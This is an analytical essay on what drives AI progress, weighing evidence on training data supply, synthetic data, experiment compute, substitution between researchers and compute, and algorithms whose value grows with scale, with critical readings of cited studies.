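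For mathematics and code, the best training set consisted entirely of rewrites. Some of the gain probably came from the human text the rewriter had trained on, which included better mathematics and code than the web pages did. This would make the result weaker evidence for synthetic data than it looks.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data by attempting tasks that a program can score. TD-Gammon did this by playing against itself, since the rules of backgammon determined who had won. Today, a developer might ask a model to rebuild existing software and run tests on the result. With more compute, the model can make more attempts at each task.

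*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such tasks can already teach a model to do better than any human example, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. But building the tasks still takes skilled people. The paper also finds that skills learned this way don't transfer widely, so developers may have to build tasks for many separate parts of a job.

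### Better data and better recipes

Better data may have contributed more to recent progress than better model designs. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment comparing the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one published recipe (a network design and its training settings). They then trained models using dataset-recipe pairs, including pairs from different years.

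The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one for OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger part of the web and uses a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han couldn't fairly compare the models by loss, because the models had trained on different kinds of text. Instead, they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. For each newer dataset or recipe, they worked out how much less compute it needed to match the score of the 2019 version. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain over six years was 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes.

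When Patel and Han changed data and recipes together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, rather than the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. They describe the effects of data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the effects on test scores can be additive even when the savings in compute overlap.

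The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of data for the largest models. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is ten million times smaller than one of 10²⁶. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model may learn something even from mediocre pages. Many recipe changes are also mainly meant to keep large training runs from failing or slowing down, and that benefit doesn't appear in small runs.

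The choice of tests also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes program code, patents and medical papers, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly use ordinary English prose. Programming tests might have reversed that result. Patel and Han also trained most combinations only once, so chance may have affected individual scores.

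Even so, the result makes it harder to separate progress due to compute from progress due to ideas. The comparison counts the compute used to train each model but not the compute used to collect and filter its data, so some of the apparent gain from data also required compute. Most of the datasets are also selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and choosing better pages from the same archive can't keep producing gains this large forever.

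### Whether human text is running out

Under the Chinchilla rule, every hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much training text, and people don't produce new text fast enough to keep up. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla estimated in 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the data used to train AI was growing by 200%.

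Forecasts of when developers will run out of text have moved later. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Two years later, the same researchers estimated the usable stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose mainly because of better filtering and because models can learn from the same text more than once.

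By one estimate, the available stock of text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute of Grok 4. Developers who train smaller models on more text would run out sooner. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the text would last until 2027.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about the supply of text. It assumes that the next generation of leading models will need about 100 times the compute and ten times the data, and that available web text will cover only about 10% of the data needed. This implies that today's models already need about as much text as there is. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about a sixteenth of the stock. The gap comes mainly from how much of the web is counted as usable.

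Developers can respond by training on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports earlier findings that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit fades quickly. But Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the repetition twice.

Better training methods can extend the benefit of repeating data. Researchers have had success with combining the predictions of several models and with strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. Random shifts and dropout served this purpose in Karpathy's version of the 1989 network. Liu and Gore go further and argue that the number of training steps is what matters, so a developer with enough varied text can reuse it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds instead that the value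 of repeated data levels off, which suggests that compute can get more out of a fixed dataset but can't replace new text indefinitely.

A developer could also keep enlarging the model on a fixed dataset, but the Chinchilla formula implies a limit to the gains. At the best ratio of model size to data, each accounts for about half of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of it. Halving the reducible loss by scaling the model and data together takes about 90 times the compute. Enlarging the model alone can therefore help no more than about two further orders of magnitude of compute spent on scaling both, as Villalobos and colleagues also found, and it would take far more compute to achieve the same gain.

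Synthetic text could relieve the shortage, but a fair test has to ensure that the model generating it hasn't learned from other human text. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then used its rewrites to train another model of the same size. A model with 3 billion parameters began to get worse after three passes through the original text. Models trained with the rewrites beat the best result from the original text at every size tested.

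The rewrites contained no outside information, so the extra compute got more out of the same text. This is the best evidence here that compute can partly make up for missing data. But the experiment used about 3,600 times less text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it doesn't show how much rewriting would add to a collection of trillions of tokens.

Forethought's reply to the data shortage depends less on finding more text. It accepts that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that they made progress in 2025 slower than it would have been with more text. Reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. Forethought also accepts that missing data could delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material showing good judgement about which experiments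 to run.

Its main argument concerns a software intelligence explosion after that point, in which AI systems would take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without many more chips. Better software achieves the same results with less compute and data, so this process wouldn't need an ever larger dataset. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

Forethought still expects two delays. Developers improve data largely by collecting what experts already know, but models that surpass the experts will have to produce better examples themselves. Models also learned existing techniques from millions of explanations and code samples, which new techniques will lack. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the process take more than twice as long.

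This reply depends on AI systems finding ways to learn from far fewer examples. People learn to do jobs without reading trillions of words, so such learning is possible. But Forethought admits that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models use data than they once did. Patel and Han's results suggest that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, the historical trend is weak evidence that models will soon need much less data.

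## How more computing speeds up experiments

Researchers find better methods mainly by trying them, and every trial takes computing time. A faster machine shortens the trial or allows a larger one in the same time. So some of the progress people credit to ideas also depended on computing power.

In 1993, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and a new design for a network to read them. Training the network on all the images would take three weeks, so one machine could test about 17 designs a year. A machine 100 times faster would finish each test in about five hours.

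### Predicting long runs from short ones

The group wanted to avoid spending three weeks on a bad design. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) pointed out that the shortcut of training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the best can pick the wrong one, because the network that does best with 10,000 images may not do best with 60,000.

They instead measured how each network's errors changed as it received more data. The error on new images (test error) falls as the training set grows. The error on the training images rises, because a larger set is harder to fit. Both approach the same limit, a. For n training images, the simplest version of their model is

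test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

The two errors add up to 2a, and the gap between them is 2b/n^α. The gap is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so researchers can draw it from a few short runs and then extend it.

Suppose a network has a test error of 5% and a training error of 1%. The limit a is then 3%, and the gap between the two errors is four percentage points. If shorter runs suggest that α is 0.5, four times as many images will halve the gap to two points, so the predicted test error is 4%.

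After training the new network on 12,000 images, the Bell Labs researchers could already see that it would beat the old one, LeNet. They forecast that its test error after training on 60,000 images would be less than half of LeNet's, and the full run gave an error close to that forecast. If training time is proportional to the number of images, a run on 12,000 would have taken about four days.

Developers can use the method to reject a bad design early, but not to come up with a good one. It also fails if the short runs end before the errors settle into the pattern. Developers still rely on the same idea. OpenAI, for example, forecast some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute.

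### One large experiment or many small ones

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, and a trial takes 1,000 days on one chip. If software can split the trial across all the chips without losing efficiency, the trial finishes in a day. Otherwise, the laboratory can run 1,000 different trials at once, but each will take almost three years.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on 12 June 2017 that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He was emailing his colleague Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, who was then one of OpenAI's backers. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

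Sutskever explained that until recently, large clusters had been useful only for running more experiments, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips to run a single experiment up to 100 times larger than one machine could handle in about the same time. OpenAI's experiments with the video game Dota 2 already used more than 1,000 processor cores each. Sutskever expected the full five-player version to require fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger.

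In another email a month later, he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers struggle to keep the details in mind, and if it takes less time, they choose a bigger model. On this view, researchers with a machine ten times faster run experiments ten times larger instead of shorter ones. Some famous cases fit this pattern only loosely: AlexNet trained for five to six days and the 1989 digit reader for three, while the strongest early version of Tesauro's backgammon network took more than a month.

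The 95% figure is one researcher's judgement, given in an email in which he also asked for ten times as many graphics chips within two months. Sutskever had also recently changed his mind. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that massive clusters "play a less important role". In his July 2017 email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too optimistic.

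Experiments, whether large or small, have taken a great deal of compute in later years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of released models.

### What new methods cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that later proved useful. He listed 36 pretraining innovations from the developers' technical reports for two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and for their direct predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the speed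 of the hardware.

| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware speed, trillion FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Network design behind the GPT models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Divides training among many chips | Negligible | 479,232 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not available |
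| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | Not available |

Barnett's estimate of the compute used for the transformer is five times OpenAI's earlier estimate, probably because Barnett counts every trial model in the paper. Even so, all the experiments ran on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one Nvidia H100's. Multi-token prediction, by contrast, took more compute than training GPT-3.

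Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some required many chips at once, such as PTD-P, which used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Chip speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation.

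Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if a government had limited compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow the development of algorithms dramatically.

His data also show that limits on computing would have affected the newest innovations most. The table shows how many fall below each limit on total FLOP, counting those that used negligible computing as allowed.

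| Limit on total FLOP | All innovations, out of 36 | Innovations from 2024, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 3 |

The easy discoveries may have come first, leaving those that take more compute. But researchers in 2024 also had more chips, and they may have used them simply because they were available. With less compute, they might have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones earlier, so they may have used much more than they needed.

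The catalogue also leaves out the compute used for failed attempts, for earlier work that an innovation built on, and for later tests of whether it still worked in larger models. It covers only pretraining methods in open models. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that researchers can introduce a useful method with little compute, but weaker that they can keep finding and confirming such methods with little compute.

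### Whether more researchers can replace compute

If compute is scarce, researchers can spend more time choosing and designing their experiments. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of research = K^0.43 × L^0.57

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, both relative to today's amounts. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. The 0.43 is one rough estimate from survey answers collected for the AI 2027 forecast.

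If compute falls to a fifth and the staff stays the same, research slows to 0.2^0.43, or about half, of its previous pace. The laboratory would need about 3.4 times as many researchers to make up for the loss. If AI systems running on the same chips did all the research, the cut would reduce both compute and research labor, and the pace would fall to a fifth.

Extra researchers may help less than the formula implies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research also depends on how well people or AI agents can divide the work and combine the results.

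A Cobb-Douglas function sets no upper limit on the pace. With enough researchers, progress could become as fast as anyone liked, even on one old computer. A more general formula allows for a limit:

pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows, so the pace approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a similar limit of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay that argues against such a bottleneck.

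Because the formula treats both inputs alike, applying it to a laboratory with today's staff and only an abacus would imply that no computer could ever speed up its research more than 32-fold. This is absurd, so a formula that fits small changes may be badly wrong for enormous ones. There may still be a limit, however.

Economists measure how easily inputs replace each other by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and scarce compute eventually holds back research however much labour there is. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ is exactly 1.

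*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If developers responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee.

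When they then measured compute by the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest model, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because the price of a FLOP fell, but each new generation of models took so much more compute that near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Developers kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't easily replace them.

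Which estimate is more relevant depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, which is the problem the Bell Labs group worked on. If researchers can learn as much from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a frontier run's compute, they need fewer large experiments. Barnett's catalogue gives some support to this view, because the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year while the compute for frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold. But he could not include the tests that closed developers run before they adopt a method.

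Both estimates also rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio *The Information* reported for OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, although the two sources may define training differently.

An incorrect ratio would cause little error if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time. In the second calculation, however, a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data provide very little evidence about how developers trade off such experiments against staff.

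Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complementing one another, but it assumes this rather than making a new estimate. Its σ also describes how tasks combine, not how compute and staff replace each other.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, labour and compute are complements.

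### Whether AI research has become self-sustaining

A software intelligence explosion would need a feedback loop in which better models help find better algorithms, and AI systems already do some of that work. Cunningham and colleagues call the loop self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or compute. They conclude the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though it appears to be getting stronger.

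Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.
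- **The effect of capability on research** is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the least certain of the three.

The third quantity would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early AI coding tools had no clear benefit for engineers, but in a 2026 survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have been about nine times as productive.

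The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and an engineer who writes code four times faster doesn't necessarily produce four times as much research. But it is an average over the whole period, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

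The calculation is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the return of 1 comes from a period when experiment compute was growing quickly. While algorithms were improving threefold a year, developers were also roughly tripling their staff and chips. If experiments and research labour are complements, more capable AI researchers would add less and less as they waited for chips, and the loop would weaken. Some algorithms may also need larger training runs before they bring any benefit.

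More compute could also strengthen the loop. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which allow more experiments and larger models. Cunningham and colleagues include this path in their theory but leave it out of the 15% threshold, so a developer's progress could accelerate even if its algorithms alone fell below that threshold.

An experiment by METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, suggests that AI agents can run out of easy improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The first improvements were cheap, but progress almost stopped once running the agents and their trials had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so newer agents or a different task might give different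 results.

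## Algorithms that pay off only with more computing

Improvements that help small models are the easiest to find, because small training runs are cheap. Some methods don't help small models but are very valuable in larger ones. A developer needs a large machine to benefit from these methods, and may need one even to notice them. If many of the best methods are like this, part of the progress that people credit to better algorithms depended on growing compute.

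### A gain that varies with compute

The compute-equivalent gain usually compares a new method with an old one at a single size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues extend it to every size by making it a function of training compute, f(C). A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on C FLOP.

If f(C) is 2 at every size, researchers call the new method scale-invariant. If f(C) is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP but doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 128 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the method is scale-dependent. A trial at 10¹⁸ FLOP alone could not distinguish the two methods.

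The gain from better chess software grows with computing power, since the overhang Hippke measured was smaller on the slow computers of the late 1980s than on later ones. Gains from new algorithms can also shrink as computing power grows. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### Estimates that use a single number

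Early estimates of algorithmic progress treated f as constant. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. If AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the best later method needed about 10¹⁶.

A later study by Epoch AI estimated a shorter halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, from a statistical model of about a hundred image-recognition systems. It also found that the estimate from Hernandez and Brown's method depends heavily on the target. Algorithmic progress looks small with an easy target and enormous with a difficult one, because an old method may need almost unlimited compute to reach a difficult target. The choice of target can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. An algorithmic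 gain that grows with compute would produce the same pattern.

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2024 they fitted a formula to hundreds of models and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months. The two figures don't quite match, since halving every eight months for 11 years would make algorithms about 93,000 times more efficient.

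Ho later collected the main estimates for language models in an article for Epoch AI. They mostly cover pretraining.

| Study | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. Some researchers compare the compute used to train pairs of models with similar ability, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

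The statistical models have a different weakness. In his, Ho assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could distort the result, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be as low as a ninth of his estimate.

Ho also doubts that inventions alone could explain such rapid progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data could account for much of the difference, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests. The other likely explanation is that a few old inventions became more valuable as compute grew.

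### Replacing the parts of a transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing innovations one at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each time, they replaced one component with an older or alternative version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain from the newer choice |
|---|---|
| A newer function (SwiGLU) for calculating each unit's output | 1.17× |
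| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the position of each token | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05× |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | 1.67× |

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once, and found that the gains from replacing them overlap. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't suit one another. Testing one old component in a modern design can therefore exaggerate how much its replacement helped. The 1.33 figure is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to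 many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7.

Going back to an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer, reduced efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research for better datasets (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) and mixture of experts (2×), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 of the 22,000 unexplained.

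### LSTMs against transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read forward. A transformer uses attention, a calculation that compares each token directly with others, and can process all the tokens in a training passage at once. To see how the difference between them changes with size, Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The reducible loss followed these curves:

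transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The exponents matter most. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer but about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. To match the loss of a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows roughly as C^0.39. This factor therefore becomes about 2.4 times larger with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

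In the measurements, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the large models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same as the modern one's 0.093. If the small difference is real, though, the modern version's advantage would nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. That is still minor compared with the switch from LSTMs.

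### The growing cost of a wrong recipe

An innovation can be scale-dependent without changing the network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice with the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saves. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, calculated the loss of a model that followed the older advice, and then found the least compute a model would need to match it with the best division between model size and training data. The table applies their formula to training runs of several sizes.

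| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130× |

The mistake made almost no difference at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested and became serious later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests that this is one reason the correction took two years. Another is that finding it required many expensive training runs. In this case, growing compute probably helped researchers discover a better method as well as benefit from it.

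The largest gains in the table are hypothetical. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the older advice would produce a model with 34 trillion parameters trained on only 480 billion tokens, and nobody is likely to have built one. Even GPT-3 did not follow the advice closely. For its compute, the formula gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. The calculation also uses the original Chinchilla fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues found faulty.

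### Multiplying the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They divided the progress since the LSTM into three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The rounded factors actually give 3,386. Because the gains multiply, each factor's share of the total is easiest to compare in logarithms, which add.

| Change | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Share of the total |
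|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers that followed Kaplan's advice | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the measured gain because developers applied them at a scale where they were worth far more than at first. That figure is a share of the gain, not the share of useful ideas that needed large machines.

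Even the scale-invariant 12% may be too high. The 2.6 includes an estimated factor of 2 for mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that find a larger gain, which grows with compute. One puts it at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. With a gain of 7×, the total would be nearly 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of it. That would also close most of the gap with Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

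### Progress compared with what

If f varies with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the method. The model's efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2× (on their assumption about mixture of experts), so by that measure there is no progress.

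Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with an ordinary transformer reflects recent inventions. A researcher who sees the 63% might conclude that the field keeps producing new ideas, when the developer has only bought more chips.

Because some algorithms pay off only with more computing power, part of the 2.8-fold annual algorithmic progress that Suleyman cites may have happened only because compute was growing too. This dependence also weakens the reply to Garfinkel that better algorithms, rather than compute, explain much of the progress since 2018.

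It also limits what we can infer from the history about larger machines. A transformer trained with a thousand times more compute would have a bigger advantage over an LSTM, but developers already use transformers, so they would get only the improvement that the transformer's scaling law predicts. To gain more, they would need another method whose value rises with compute, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

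### Which innovations need large machines

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago studied the same question with a different set of innovations. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until compute is plentiful.

They first estimated gains from published results. The original transformer matched the quality of a rival translation system with about 1/23 of its training compute, and a larger version matched another system with about 1/52, so they estimated the transformer's gain at 20× to 50×. They estimated a gain of 7× to 11× for mixture of experts and classed both innovations as compute-dependent.

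They then tested five other innovations on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, gives the test model's size as 165 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the standard model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model needed.

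| Innovation | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

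Multi-query attention and sparse attention made the smaller model worse and had little effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification. But the gain from the three methods they classify as compute-independent fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger, so by the same reasoning those methods also depend on compute, helping less as it grows. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

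Some of the results are inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention reached 3.535, both better than the standard model's 3.542. A method that beats the standard model within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the published gains are 0.96 and 0.93.

Multi-query attention is also a poor test, because its main purpose is to make a finished model faster, and an experiment that measures only training loss cannot detect that benefit. In its inventor's measurements, the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed barely changed. Sparse attention is a similarly poor test because it helps most with very long texts.

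Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain but doesn't show the calculation. Multiplying the study's estimates from published results and comparing their logarithms gives a share of 86 to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations have the switch to transformers as their largest gain, and separate gains overlap when researchers combine them.

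Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that these advances became more valuable with scale. According to Barnett, the experiments in the original transformer paper needed only eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was already several times better than an LSTM in tiny models. Researchers could therefore discover it with modest equipment, though they couldn't have learned from one small trial how valuable it would become.

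Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often predict large-scale results from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than most independent researchers can get. Both could be right, since experiments may need far less compute than a frontier run but still more than was available a few years ago.

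### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments of Gundlach and colleagues stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to 2023 models means extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. The fits are very close within the tested range, but the same slopes may not continue beyond it. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated even further, which Ho calls heroic.

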